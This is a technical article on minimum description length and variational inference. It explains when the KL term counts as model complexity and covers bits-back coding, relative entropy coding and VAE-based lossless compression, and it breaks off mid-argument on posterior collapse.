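# Minimum description length and the variational evidence lower bound: when the KL penalty counts as model complexity

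## Codes, model selection by compression, and variational inference

Minimum description length (MDL) is the principle of choosing the statistical model that gives the shortest total description of the data, including the description of the model itself. Variational inference is a way of training a model under uncertainty. Applied to a neural network, it fits a probability distribution over the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine the network's output, rather than a single value for each. MDL came from coding theory and variational inference from Bayesian statistics, but the quantity that variational inference minimises can be read as a description length in bits.

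That quantity is the sum of a term that measures how badly the network fits the data and a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence that measures how far the fitted distribution over the weights has moved from a starting distribution. Machine-learning researchers often call the divergence the complexity of the model. They can mean that it counts the bits needed to send the weights, that it agrees with the complexity term of MDL theory, or that a network with a small divergence will do about as well on new data as on old. Each of these is a mathematical claim with its own conditions, and stating them requires some coding theory.

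### Probabilities as code lengths

A code gives every possible message its own string of 0s and 1s. MDL works with prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, so that a receiver can cut a long stream into messages without commas. Short codewords are scarce. Only two strings have length one and only four have length two, and each short codeword in use rules out all the longer strings that start with it. Kraft's inequality makes the scarcity exact: a prefix code with lengths $L(z)$ exists if and only if

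$$\sum_z 2^{-L(z)} \le 1.$$

Given any probability distribution $P$, we can assign each message $z$ a codeword length by rounding $-\log_2 P(z)$ up to a whole number, so that likely messages get short codewords. Because the probabilities sum to one, these lengths satisfy the Kraft inequality, and a prefix code with these lengths exists. Conversely, the lengths $L(z)$ of any prefix code define numbers $2^{-L(z)}$ that behave like probabilities, except that they may sum to less than one. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) treats this correspondence as the most important idea in the subject.

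If the code treats a whole data set as one message, rounding $-\log P$ up to a whole number of bits adds less than one bit to the total, so MDL theory ignores the rounding and uses $-\log P$ itself as the code length. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) notes that arithmetic coding, a practical compression method, needs only a small overhead beyond this length. The length is in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms, and one nat equals about 1.44 bits.

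Suppose a sequence of 10,000 binary digits contains 2,000 ones. Sending it digit by digit takes 10,000 bits. A code based on a biased coin that shows a one with probability 1/5 uses $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits for each one and $\log_2(5/4) \approx 0.32$ bits for each zero, or about 7,219 bits in total. This saving counts only because the sender and receiver could have agreed on the code before seeing the sequence. Anyone who has already seen the sequence can invent a code that sends it as the single digit "1". But any code fixed in advance can shorten fewer than one in a million of all sequences of a given length by more than 20 bits.

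Shannon's theory adds that the matching code is also the best one on average. If the data really come from $P$, no code has a shorter expected length than the one with lengths $-\log P$. Anyone who uses a code built on another distribution $Q$ pays an average surcharge of

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[\log P(z) - \log Q(z)\big],$$

and this surcharge is the KL divergence from $P$ to $Q$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. In the example, a fair-coin code wastes about 0.28 bits per digit. The divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the two distributions matters.

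In the usual setup for a network that learns to label images, a sender knows both the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and their labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and must transmit the labels to a receiver who knows only the inputs. The two have agreed beforehand on everything that does not depend on the labels, including the network's architecture. Grünwald explains that the code length of the inputs can be left out, because a fixed code for them would add the same length to every candidate model's total and could not change which model is selected.

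With ten equally likely labels and no model, each label takes 3.32 bits to encode. A network with weights $w$ assigns probabilities $p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$, which give the labels a total code length of $-\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$. This is much shorter if the network predicts well. The sum is also the cross-entropy loss that ordinary training minimises. But the receiver does not have $w$, so the full code length must also account for the weights, and forms of MDL differ mainly in how they do this.

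### The minimum description length principle

The founding paper, Rissanen's *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (1978), applied the idea to time series. Rissanen observed that the number of digits needed to write down a sequence depends on the model assumed for it. Minimising that number therefore selects the model's structure, such as the number of parameters, as well as the parameter values.

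Fitting a curve to $n$ points shows why the total code length has to include the bits that describe the model. A polynomial of degree $n-1$ passes through every point, so it fits the noise too and usually predicts new points badly. It leaves no errors to send, but its $n$ coefficients take many bits. A straight line has only two coefficients but may leave large errors, which also take many bits. The total tends to be shortest for a curve between these two that is fairly simple and fits fairly well.

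In principle, any computer program that prints the data could serve as a description of them. The length of the shortest such program is the Kolmogorov complexity, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin introduced independently in the 1960s. No algorithm can compute it in general. Practical MDL instead considers only codes that come from a set of candidate models fixed in advance.

Rissanen did not want the method to assume that one of the candidate models is true. He saw a model as a language for describing regularities in the data. Preferring short descriptions is therefore a strategy for learning from limited data and does not require believing that the world is simple. However, Grünwald reports that when none of the candidates is close to the process that generated the data, both MDL and Bayesian methods sometimes pick a poor approximation even though a better one is available.

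Before Rissanen, Wallace and Boulton proposed choosing hypotheses by message length in 1968, an approach that became known as minimum message length (MML). MML and MDL often give similar answers, but they optimise different things. Lanterman (2000), in *Schwarz, Wallace, and Rissanen*, traces the difference to how each method chooses a code, since no code is short for all data. Wallace minimised the expected length, averaged over a prior distribution that expresses beliefs about the parameters. Rissanen wanted a guarantee for the worst case, whatever the data, and MDL uses priors as a device for making codes short.

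### Four codes for one model class

A network architecture is a model class, a family of distributions $p(y \mid x, w)$ with one for each setting of the weights. Let $\hat w(y)$ be the weights that fit the labels best. If the receiver already knew these weights, the labels could be encoded in length $-\log p(y \mid x, \hat w(y))$, the best length in hindsight. No code can achieve this length for every possible labelling, because the implied probabilities would sum to more than one. A code's regret is the amount by which its length exceeds the hindsight length.

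The oldest solution is the two-part code. The sender first transmits a setting of the weights and then the labels with the help of those weights, for a total of

$$L_{\text{two-part}} = \min_w \big[ L(w) - \log p(y \mid x, w) \big].$$

Writing down a real-valued weight exactly would take infinitely many digits, so the sender has to round the weights to a grid. Lanterman stresses that this differs from rounding real-valued data, where a finer grid adds the same constant to every model's code length and doesn't affect the comparison. Finer weights take more bits but improve the fit, so the sender must also choose their precision. The negative logarithm of a probability density at one exact weight vector is not a code length. The scheme also leaves the choice of the code $L(w)$ open, and a bad choice gives a good model a long total code length.

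The Bayesian code avoids sending any particular weights. Sender and receiver agree on a prior $p(w)$, average the predictions over it, and code the labels with the resulting single distribution:

$$L_{\text{Bayes}} = -\log \int p(w)\, p(y \mid x, w)\, dw.$$

If both codes use the same prior on a countable set of weights, the Bayesian length never exceeds the two-part length, because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term.

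The normalized maximum likelihood (NML) code starts from the hindsight probabilities and divides them by their sum over all possible labellings $y'$, which turns them into a genuine distribution. Its length is

$$L_{\text{NML}} = -\log p(y \mid x, \hat w(y)) + \log \sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x, \hat w(y')).$$

The last term is the parametric complexity of the model class. It does not depend on the labels, so the NML code has the same regret on every data set. Shtarkov proved in 1987 that no other code has a smaller worst-case regret.

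The prequential code sends the labels in order. Before each one, sender and receiver both train the model on the labels already sent and use it to predict the next:

$$L_{\text{preq}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p\big(y_i \mid x_i, \hat w(y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\big).$$

The sender transmits no weights, since the receiver can repeat the training. A model that learns slowly pays through poor early predictions.

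Two tosses of a coin of unknown bias are enough to show how the codes differ. If the bias is chosen after seeing the tosses to fit them best, two heads take zero bits to encode, because the best-fitting coin always lands heads, and a head followed by a tail takes two bits, because the best-fitting coin is fair.

| Code | Length for two heads (bits) | Length for head, then tail (bits) | Largest regret (bits) |
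|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part, equal codewords for biases 0, ½ and 1 | 1.58 | 3.58 | 1.58 |
| Bayesian, uniform prior on the bias | 1.58 | 2.58 | 1.58 |
| NML | 1.32 | 3.32 | 1.32 |
| Prequential, half a head and half a tail added to the counts | 1.42 | 3.00 | 1.42 |

The NML code has the lowest worst-case regret by definition. The two-part code is wasteful because it reserves codewords that the sender will never use, such as the one for "fair coin, then two heads". The prequential code needs its added half counts because without them, a model fitted to a single head would give tails zero probability, and a tail on the second toss would take infinitely many bits to encode.

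Parametric complexity measures how many different data sets a model class can fit well. For a finite list of $M$ distributions, it tends to $\log M$ as the sample grows, because enough data makes it possible to tell them all apart. It can also differ between classes with the same number of parameters. Stevens' law and Fechner's law both relate the physical strength of a stimulus to its perceived strength and have two free parameters. In an experiment that Grünwald recounts, Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt generated many samples of four points each from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to them. Stevens' law fitted better in 67% of the trials. It is more flexible than Fechner's law and has the larger parametric complexity.

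Nobody can compute the parametric complexity of a neural network directly. With ten classes and 60,000 images, the sum runs over $10^{60000}$ labellings, and each term requires the best-fitting network for that labelling. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) therefore uses prequential coding instead. In the extreme case where a network can fit every labelling perfectly, though, each term equals one, so the parametric complexity is $n \log 10$, which equals the code length of the labels without any model.

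The four codes belong to one theory because they give nearly the same code lengths for many classical models. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, show that for sufficiently regular classes with $k$ parameters, suitable versions of all four have a regret of $\tfrac{k}{2}\log n$ plus a bounded amount, though the prequential code achieves this only on average. These classes are mainly exponential families, such as the normal and Poisson distributions, and their close relatives.

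### The variational objective

Variational inference starts from the Bayesian code. Let $D$ stand for the labels, with the inputs taken as known. The prior $p(w)$ is the distribution over weights that sender and receiver agree on before they see the labels. A common choice makes every weight normal with mean zero. Bayes' rule turns it into the exact posterior,

$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D) = \int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

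The denominator $p(D)$, called the evidence or marginal likelihood, is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. Its negative logarithm is the Bayesian code length.

For a network with millions of weights the integral is out of reach, and so is the exact posterior. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a distribution $q(w)$ from a family that is easy to handle, often one with a separate mean and standard deviation for each weight. This is the variational posterior, and training adjusts it to bring it close to the exact one. Closeness here means a small KL divergence. Writing out the divergence and inserting Bayes' rule gives

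$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w \mid D)\big) = \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log q(w) - \log p(w) - \log p(D \mid w)\big] + \log p(D),$$

and rearranging the terms gives

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\big[-\log p(D \mid w)\big]}_{\text{expected misfit}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w)\big)}_{\text{KL term}} = \underbrace{-\log p(D)}_{\text{Bayesian code length}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w \mid D)\big)}_{\text{posterior gap}}.$$

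The left side is the training objective, which is tractable because one can draw weights from $q$, measure the misfit, and compare $q$ with the prior. On the right side, the evidence does not depend on $q$, so every reduction in the objective shrinks the posterior gap by the same amount. Since the gap is never negative, minus the objective never exceeds $\log p(D)$ and is therefore called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Measured in bits, the objective is the variational code length, which exceeds the Bayesian code length by the posterior gap.

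In the coin example, with a uniform prior and two heads observed, the exact posterior gives more weight to coins that favour heads. If $q$ equals this posterior, the expected misfit is 0.96 bits and the KL term is 0.62 bits, which sum to the Bayesian length of 1.58 bits in the table. If $q$ instead stays at the prior, the KL term is zero, the expected misfit rises to 2.89 bits, and the posterior gap is 1.30 bits.

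The KL term penalizes precision in a network weight. Under a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight whose variational posterior has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 contributes 3.3 bits. Narrowing the standard deviation to 0.01 raises this to 6.6 bits, and the difference is about the number of bits needed to encode one more decimal digit.

### Three meanings of "complexity"

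Statements that link this objective to MDL tend to be brief. The abstract of *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* presents its variational method as "equivalently" a minimum description length loss function. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, are more explicit and give three readings of the objective: a code length, a measure of how badly $q$ matches the posterior, and a bound on the evidence. All of these concern the sum of the two terms. Calling the KL term alone the model's complexity is a further claim, and people mean at least three things by it.

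The claim that the KL term equals the net number of bits needed to send the weights goes back to 1993. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, Hinton and van Camp proposed adding Gaussian noise to the weights during training and penalising the information that the noisy weights still carry. Bits-back coding justifies the claim by providing a transmission scheme with this net length, in which the receiver recovers the random bits that the sender used to pick the weights. Both sides must fix the prior before seeing the labels, but the scheme does not require a large sample, a good match between $q$ and the exact posterior, or any assumption about where the data came from.

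The claim that the KL term approaches the parametric complexity of MDL theory as the data grow requires a limit theorem, because the two quantities are defined differently. Unlike parametric complexity, the KL term depends on the prior, on $q$ and on the observed labels. The two theories also divide the total differently. MDL adds its complexity term to the misfit of the best weights, while variational inference adds the KL term to a misfit averaged over $q$. The theorem would need conditions on the model class, the prior, the quality of $q$ and the number of data points relative to the number of weights.

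The generalization claim is that a small KL term limits the generalization gap, the difference between a network's error on new data and its error on the training data. Hinton and van Camp open with a version of it: networks generalize well if their weights contain much less information than the training labels do. Unlike coding, a guarantee of this kind requires an assumption that connects the training data with the new data, usually that both are independent draws from one distribution. The claim also differs from the more familiar observation, which *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* (2023) credits to a large literature, that models with a shorter description length are more likely to generalize, because a description length also includes the misfit. A network whose $q$ stays equal to the prior has a KL term of zero and a small generalization gap, because it has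 learned nothing and does equally badly on old and new data.

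## How bits-back coding turns the KL term into a cost in bits

Writing out a network's weights to many decimal places takes far more bits than the KL term indicates. Bits-back coding accounts for the difference. The sender uses some unrelated data to choose the exact value of each weight, and the receiver later recovers those data from the weights. Subtracting the bits that carried the unrelated data from the total gives the description length of the weights.

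### Choosing with borrowed bits

The technique is older than its use on neural networks. Lecture notes from Monash University (2005) trace it to a 1986 paper by Chris Wallace and call it "borrowed bits". Wallace wanted to sort items into classes by compression, using a message that names each item's class and then describes the item as a member of that class. The early algorithm gave slightly inconsistent estimates. Wallace (1991) proposed a "novel coding trick" to fix this in *Classification by minimum-message-length inference*, a paper from a 1990 conference.

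Wallace and Dowe (2000), in *MML clustering of multi-state, Poisson, von Mises circular and Gaussian distributions*, illustrate the trick with an item that lies exactly midway between two equally common classes. Naming a class takes one bit, but both names lead to equally short descriptions of the item, so the sender can use either. The sender can therefore look at the next bit of the remaining message, name the first class if it is 0 and the second if it is 1, and leave that bit out, making the message one bit shorter. The receiver decodes the item, works out that it lay midway between the classes, and restores the missing bit from the class name.

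A network weight offers the same freedom on a larger scale, because many nearby values predict the labels almost equally well. Hinton and van Camp, who coined the name "bits back", used random bits to choose among these values with probabilities given by $q$.

Decoding random bits with a prefix code matched to $q$ produces a sample from $q$. Suppose $q$ gives four values the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and the code assigns them the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. Decoding a stream of fair coin flips then produces the first value half the time, since half of all streams start with 0, and the other values also appear with the right probabilities. Anyone who knows $q$ and sees the third value can recover the bits that produced it, 110. *Data Compression with Relative Entropy Coding* (Flamich, 2024) explains that the stream can be a compressed file that the receiver also wants, because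 the output of a good compressor looks like fair coin flips.

For a single weight $w$, the whole transmission runs as follows.

1. The sender trains the network on the labels and obtains $q$.
2. The sender uses random bits to pick a value $w$ from a fine grid with spacing $t$. Each grid value has a probability of about $t\,q(w)$, so the choice uses up $-\log t - \log q(w)$ nats of random bits.
3. The sender transmits $w$ with a code built on the prior, which takes $-\log t - \log p(w)$ nats.
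4. The sender transmits the labels with the help of the network's predictions at $w$, which takes $-\log p(D \mid w)$ nats.
5. The receiver decodes $w$ and then the labels, runs the same training algorithm on them, and obtains the same $q$.
6. Knowing both $q$ and $w$, the receiver reconstructs the random bits from step 2.

The net cost of the weight is the length sent in step 3 minus the length recovered in step 6:

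$$\big[-\log t - \log p(w)\big] - \big[-\log t - \log q(w)\big] = \log \frac{q(w)}{p(w)}.$$

The average of this over draws from $q$ is $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, the KL term. The spacing $t$ cancels because a grid ten times finer adds 2.30 nats to both the amount sent and the amount recovered. The sender can therefore make the grid as fine as desired without increasing the net message length. The grid only has to be fine enough that neither density changes much from one grid value to the next. The spacing also cancels when there are many weights, and if $q$ and the prior both treat the weights as independent, their KL terms add up.

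### The cost of one weight

Take a single weight whose prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written $N(0,1)$, and let $q$ be $N(0.5,\,0.1^2)$. This $q$ is the exact posterior if, for example, the data are 99 measurements of an unknown number $w$, their errors are normal with standard deviation 1, and their average is 0.505. With $t = 0.001$, the sender transmits about 7.96 nats on average and the receiver recovers about 6.02. The net cost is 1.93 nats, or 2.79 bits. It also follows directly from the formula for two normal distributions that Hinton and van Camp give:

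$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \log\frac{\sigma_p}{\sigma_q} + \frac{\sigma_q^2 + (\mu_q-\mu_p)^2}{2\sigma_p^2} - \frac12 .$$

Keeping the mean and the grid fixed and changing only the width of $q$ gives these costs:

| Choice of $w$ | Sent (nats) | Returned (nats) | Net (nats) | Net (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 7.952 | 0 | 7.952 | 11.47 |
| Standard deviation 0.01 | 7.952 | 3.722 | 4.230 | 6.10 |
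| Standard deviation 0.1 | 7.957 | 6.024 | 1.933 | 2.79 |
| Standard deviation 0.5 | 8.077 | 7.634 | 0.443 | 0.64 |

The number of bits sent hardly changes from row to row. Nearly all of the saving comes from the bits the receiver gets back, which increase with the width of $q$ because picking one value from a wider range takes more random bits.

The first row is a two-part code, with no random choice and no bits recovered. Hinton and van Camp show that, with a normal prior and a fixed grid, the number of bits used to encode each weight is proportional to the weight's square, apart from a constant. Minimising the total length is then the same as training with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. They object that this code does not account for how precisely the network needs each weight.

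A sender who cannot get bits back would do better with a coarser grid. Wallace and Dowe put the best spacing at about $\sqrt{12/F}$, where $F$ is the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the data determine the parameter. In the measurement example, $F$ is 99 and the spacing is 0.35. The average total message length, including the extra misfit from rounding, is then only about a quarter of a bit longer than with bits-back coding. So for one well-measured weight, the KL term is close to the number of bits needed to send a sensibly rounded value. But in a network, the right precision differs from weight to weight and depends on the labels, so a two-part code would need to send the precisions as well. With bits-back coding, the sender never sends the mean or the width of $q$, because the receiver recomputes them.

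### An identity that holds at every sample size

The last row of the table is the cheapest, but noisier weights also predict the labels less well. Adding the misfit to the net cost of the weights gives the net length of the whole message for a particular draw $w$. Bayes' rule says that $p(w)\,p(D \mid w) = p(D)\,p(w \mid D)$, and therefore

$$\log\frac{q(w)}{p(w)} - \log p(D \mid w) = -\log p(D) + \log\frac{q(w)}{p(w \mid D)}.$$

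Averaging both sides over $q$ gives the identity behind the ELBO, which states that the variational code length equals the Bayesian code length plus the posterior gap, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(w \mid D))$. In the transmission scheme, this gap is the number of extra bits the sender needs because $q$ differs from the exact posterior. The identity holds for any number of labels, whether or not different weights give the same predictions.

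If $q$ is the exact posterior, the last logarithm is zero for every $w$, so the net message length equals the Bayesian code length whichever value the random bits select. In the measurement example, a draw of 0.5 takes a net 2.43 nats to encode, and a draw of 0.3 takes 0.35 nats, which is 2.08 nats less. But the measurements fit 0.3 less well and take 2.08 nats more to describe, so the total is the same for both draws.

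If the sender widens $q$ to a standard deviation of 0.5, the KL term falls by 1.49 nats and the expected misfit rises by 11.88 nats. The message grows by 10.39 nats, which is the KL divergence from the wider $q$ to the exact posterior. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) states this identity with the two arguments of the divergence reversed. The reversed divergence is only 1.13 nats here.

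### What the refund requires

The sender and the receiver must fix the prior before anyone sees the labels. If the sender adjusts the prior to the data, the receiver cannot decode the weights without a description of the adjusted prior, and the total must include the length of that description. Hinton and van Camp fit the prior's mean and variance during training but do not count the bits needed to send these two numbers.

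The receiver must also be able to reproduce $q$ exactly, so the training algorithm has to give the same result on both sides. Hinton and van Camp note that the sender can communicate random initial weights by the same method without adding to the net message length. These weights come from a distribution that both sides already know, so the receiver gets back as many bits as it takes to send them. If the two training runs differ slightly, for instance because of rounding on different hardware, the receiver still decodes the labels correctly, since this requires only the prior and $w$, but it recovers the returned bits incorrectly.

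Finally, the sender needs other data for the returned bits to carry, and often a lot of it. A million weights like the one in the example would need about 8.7 million bits of other data. By Blier and Ollivier's count, the 60,000 training labels of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, take only about 199,000 bits to send without any model. If the sender has nothing else to transmit, sending the weights uses the full gross number of bits.

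These practical demands matter less when the code length is used only to compare models. Wallace and Dowe remark that nobody has to construct the message, since calculating its length is enough. The condition on the prior still matters, because a prior chosen after seeing the labels makes the calculated length too small.

These requirements matter to someone who wants to store a trained network in a small file. The bits can be recovered only if the receiver has the labels, which are needed to rerun the training and recover $q$. Havasi, Peharz and Hernández-Lobato (2018), in *Minimal Random Code Learning*, point out that the bits-back argument therefore gives the code length for weights and labels sent together, and leaves open whether the weights alone can be sent in the same number of bits. They add that Bayesian Compression, an earlier method motivated by the bits-back argument, encodes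 one fixed set of weights in the conventional way.

Flamich describes a case in which the receiver can recover bits without labels. Some language models compute the same function after a suitable rotation of their weight matrices, so the sender uses bits from the rest of the compressed file to choose the rotation. With a little extra information about signs, the receiver puts the matrices into a standard form, identifies the rotation, and recovers the bits. This reduced the storage size of large language models by up to 5–7%. The saving is much smaller than the full saving in the bits-back argument because it comes only from the freedom to rotate.

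### Sending a random sample without a refund

Relative entropy coding sends a draw from $q$ in about as many bits as the KL term, and the receiver needs neither the labels nor $q$. The sender and receiver use identical random number generators with the same seed to draw the same long list of weight vectors from the prior. The sender selects an entry whose distribution is close to $q$ and transmits its position, which the receiver uses to look up the weights.

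In the version by Havasi and colleagues, the list has $K = \exp(\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p))$ entries. The sender gives each entry $w_k$ the score $q(w_k)/p(w_k)$ and picks one at random with probability proportional to its score. Sending its position on the list takes $\log K$ nats, which equals the KL term. For the one-weight example, $K$ is about 7, so the position fits into three bits.

The result is only approximately a draw from $q$. Seven draws from the prior have about a 40% chance of including at least one value between 0.4 and 0.6, where $q$ places 68% of its probability. A somewhat longer list of draws reduces the error. Havasi and colleagues prove that the error becomes small once $\log K$ exceeds the KL term by a margin that depends on how much $\log(q/p)$ varies between draws. They used no margin in their experiments and still got good results.

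Exact sampling is also possible, with a small overhead. Havasi and colleagues cite a theorem that Harsha and co-workers published in 2010, whose proof gives a scheme with an expected length of at most

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) + 2\log\big(\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+1\big) + \text{a constant}.$$

For a KL term of a million bits, the logarithmic part is about 40 bits. No scheme can have an expected length below the mutual information between the data and the weights. This bound equals the average KL term if averaging $q$ over all possible data sets gives the prior, which Havasi and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. Some overhead is unavoidable in general. Flamich proves that for many independent copies of the same problem, the overhead usually grows at least as fast as half the logarithm of the number of copies.

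The main obstacle is computing time. Flamich shows that any exact method that draws candidates from the prior one by one and selects among them must examine, on average, at least $\max_w q(w)/p(w)$ candidates, which is about 11 for the single weight in the example. The approximate recipe is little better as the number of weights grows, since it needs a list of about $10^{84}$ entries for a hundred such weights.

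Havasi and colleagues' method, MIRACLE, avoids this by randomly splitting the weights into small blocks and giving each block its own bit budget. A 16-bit budget, for instance, requires a list of only 65,536 entries. During training, the penalty on a block's KL term rises whenever the block exceeds its budget and falls otherwise. The algorithm then encodes one block, freezes its weights at the values sent, and trains the remaining blocks a little further to compensate for an unlucky draw. Havasi and colleagues tested MIRACLE on the image classifiers LeNet-5, for MNIST, and the larger VGG-16, for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs.

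| Network | Encoding | Size | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | Uncompressed | 1,720 kB | 0.7% |
| LeNet-5 | Bayesian Compression | 2.3 kB | 1.0% |
| LeNet-5 | MIRACLE, lowest error | 3.03 kB | 0.69% |
| LeNet-5 | MIRACLE, smallest file | 1.52 kB | 0.96% |
| VGG-16 | Uncompressed | 60 MB | 6.5% |
| VGG-16 | Bayesian Compression | 525 kB | 9.2% |
| VGG-16 | MIRACLE, lowest error | 384 kB | 6.57% |
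| VGG-16 | MIRACLE, smallest file | 135 kB | 10.0% |

The file consists almost entirely of list positions, so its size is essentially the number of blocks times the bits allowed for each. The KL budget therefore becomes a real file size for weights sent without any labels. Some of the compression does not come from the coding scheme, because Havasi and colleagues also forced groups of weights in the largest layers to share values. They found that this typically improved the compression rate by a factor of about 1.5.

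## KL terms that do not measure the model

Bits-back coding works for anything the sender picks at random and the receiver can later reconstruct. Several widely used training objectives therefore contain a KL divergence with the same formula as the KL term over weights and a similar meaning in bits, but those bits do not encode the network. A KL divergence can measure the model's complexity only if it compares two distributions over the model's weights.

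### A latent variable for every example

The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), is a model that learns to generate data such as images. It treats each image $x_i$ as the product of a short hidden vector $z_i$, called a latent variable, whose prior $p(z)$ is a standard normal distribution. One network, the decoder, turns $z_i$ into probabilities for the pixels. A second network, the encoder, takes the image and outputs the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution $q(z \mid x_i)$ over the latent variable. With $w$ for the decoder's weights, training on $N$ images minimises

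$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x_i)}\big[-\log p(x_i \mid z, w)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x_i)\,\|\,p(z)\big) \Big).$$

The data to be sent are now the images instead of the labels, and each image has its own KL divergence. If the average is 20 nats, the total is 20,000 nats for 1,000 images and 1.2 million nats for 60,000, even if the decoder is the same. The total includes no term for the weights $w$. Kingma and Welling fit a single value for each weight and add only a small weight-decay penalty.

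In an appendix, they also derive an objective with a distribution $q(w)$ over the weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(w)}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(\text{misfit}_i + \text{latent KL}_i\big)\Big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

The latent divergence appears $N$ times and the weight divergence once. Only the weight divergence measures the model's complexity, as the KL terms in the previous sections do, and the standard VAE leaves it out.

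In an extreme case, a decoder with enough weights could ignore $z$ and assign probability 1/60,000 to each of 60,000 training images. Each image would then take 15.9 bits to encode, and every latent KL would be zero, because the images would be stored in the weights, whose description length the bound does not count. Kingma and Welling's experiments show a milder version of this problem. They found that surplus latent variables did not cause overfitting, which they credit to the regularising effect of the bound. But they still reduced the number of hidden units from 500 to 200 on a smaller data set of faces to prevent overfitting.

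### Sending real images

A sender and receiver who compress images with a VAE both need the trained networks. The sender uses spare bits to pick $z$ from $q(z \mid x)$, and the receiver recovers those bits by running the encoder on the decoded image, without repeating any training. The average net code length for an image is its misfit plus its latent KL.

The spare bits can come from the compressed file itself, since the bits that encode one image can select the latent variable of the next. Brendan Frey described this chaining in 1997, but arithmetic coding made it awkward. An arithmetic decoder returns symbols in the order they were encoded, whereas chaining needs the most recent ones first. Frey's workaround typically wasted 2 to 32 bits per step. *Practical Lossless Compression with Latent Variables using Bits Back Coding* (Townsend, Bird and Barber, 2019) avoided this waste by switching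 to asymmetric numeral systems, a coding method that works like a stack. *HiLLoC* (Townsend, Bird and colleagues, 2019) then scaled the method up to colour photographs, using a VAE with 24 layers of latent variables trained only on 32 by 32 pixel images.

The table gives the results in bits per dimension, where a grey pixel has one dimension and a colour pixel three.

| Test images | Misfit plus latent KL | Achieved by bits-back coding | Best general-purpose codec tested |
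|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, black and white | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| MNIST, grey levels | 1.39 | 1.41 | 1.42 |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 pixels | 4.18 | 4.20 | 4.52 |
| ImageNet, full-size photographs | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.37 |

The achieved lengths are within about 1.5% of the objective, so for these models the latent KL counts bits in an actual code. For each image, the objective still exceeds the ideal length $-\log p(x)$ by a posterior gap. *Improving Lossless Compression Rates via Monte Carlo Bits-Back Coding* (Ruan, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) removes this gap asymptotically with codes built on tighter bounds.

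None of these figures includes the networks. Judging by the layer sizes that Townsend and colleagues report for grey-level MNIST, the encoder and decoder together have about 500,000 weights. At 32 bits each, the weights would take 16 million bits, while the 10,000 compressed test images take only 11 million. Storing the weights at lower precision would take fewer bits, but the compressed images are only about 80,000 bits smaller than with the best general-purpose codec. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that sending the model takes extra bits and suggest spreading them over a large number of images.

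### The first image in the chain

The first image has no earlier one to supply its spare bits. In the MNIST experiments, starting the chain took around 400 bits, or 0.04 bits per image over the whole test set. A black-and-white digit takes only about 150 bits net, so for a single digit the start-up bits would outnumber those for the image. With one image and nothing else to send, the code length for the latent variable is the full $-\log p(z)$ instead of the KL divergence.

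Larger images and deeper models need more initial bits. *HiLLoC* supplied them by compressing the first five photographs with FLIF, an ordinary lossless image format. *Bit-Swap* (Kingma, Abbeel and Ho, 2019) instead changed the coding order, which reduces the number of initial bits needed for models with several layers of latent variables.

Some applications cannot spread this overhead over many items. *Proteus* (Qiu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compresses laser scans that vehicles share over unreliable wireless links, where each scan must be decodable even if the previous one never arrives. It splits the binary digits of each distance measurement into groups. The encoder first compresses a middle group without a latent variable. It then uses the resulting bits to select the latent variable for the most significant digits, so each scan supplies its own initial bits.

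On a data set of street scans, removing bits-back coding made the files 20% longer, while keeping it but starting from dummy bits made them 31% longer. According to Qiu and colleagues, the two variants should in theory perform equally for a single scan, because recovering dummy bits is worthless, but the second needed extra padding to prevent decoding failures.

### Why a strong decoder leaves the latent variable unused

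In many VAEs with powerful decoders, training drives $q(z \mid x)$ to the prior for every example, so the latent variable $z$ carries no information about $x$. Researchers often attributed this posterior collapse to the optimiser, because early in training $z$ carries little information about $x$ and the quickest way to reduce the loss is to set the latent KL to zero. In *Variational Lossy Autoencoder*, Chen, Kingma and colleagues (2016) used bits-back coding to argue that collapse can be the best solution even for a perfect optimiser.

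Their argument concerns autoregressive decoders, which predict each pixel or word from the ones before it. With enough capacity, such a decoder can represent any distribution over images without using $z$. The average code length satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{misfit} + \text{latent KL}\big] \;\ge\; H(\text{data}) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big)\big],$$

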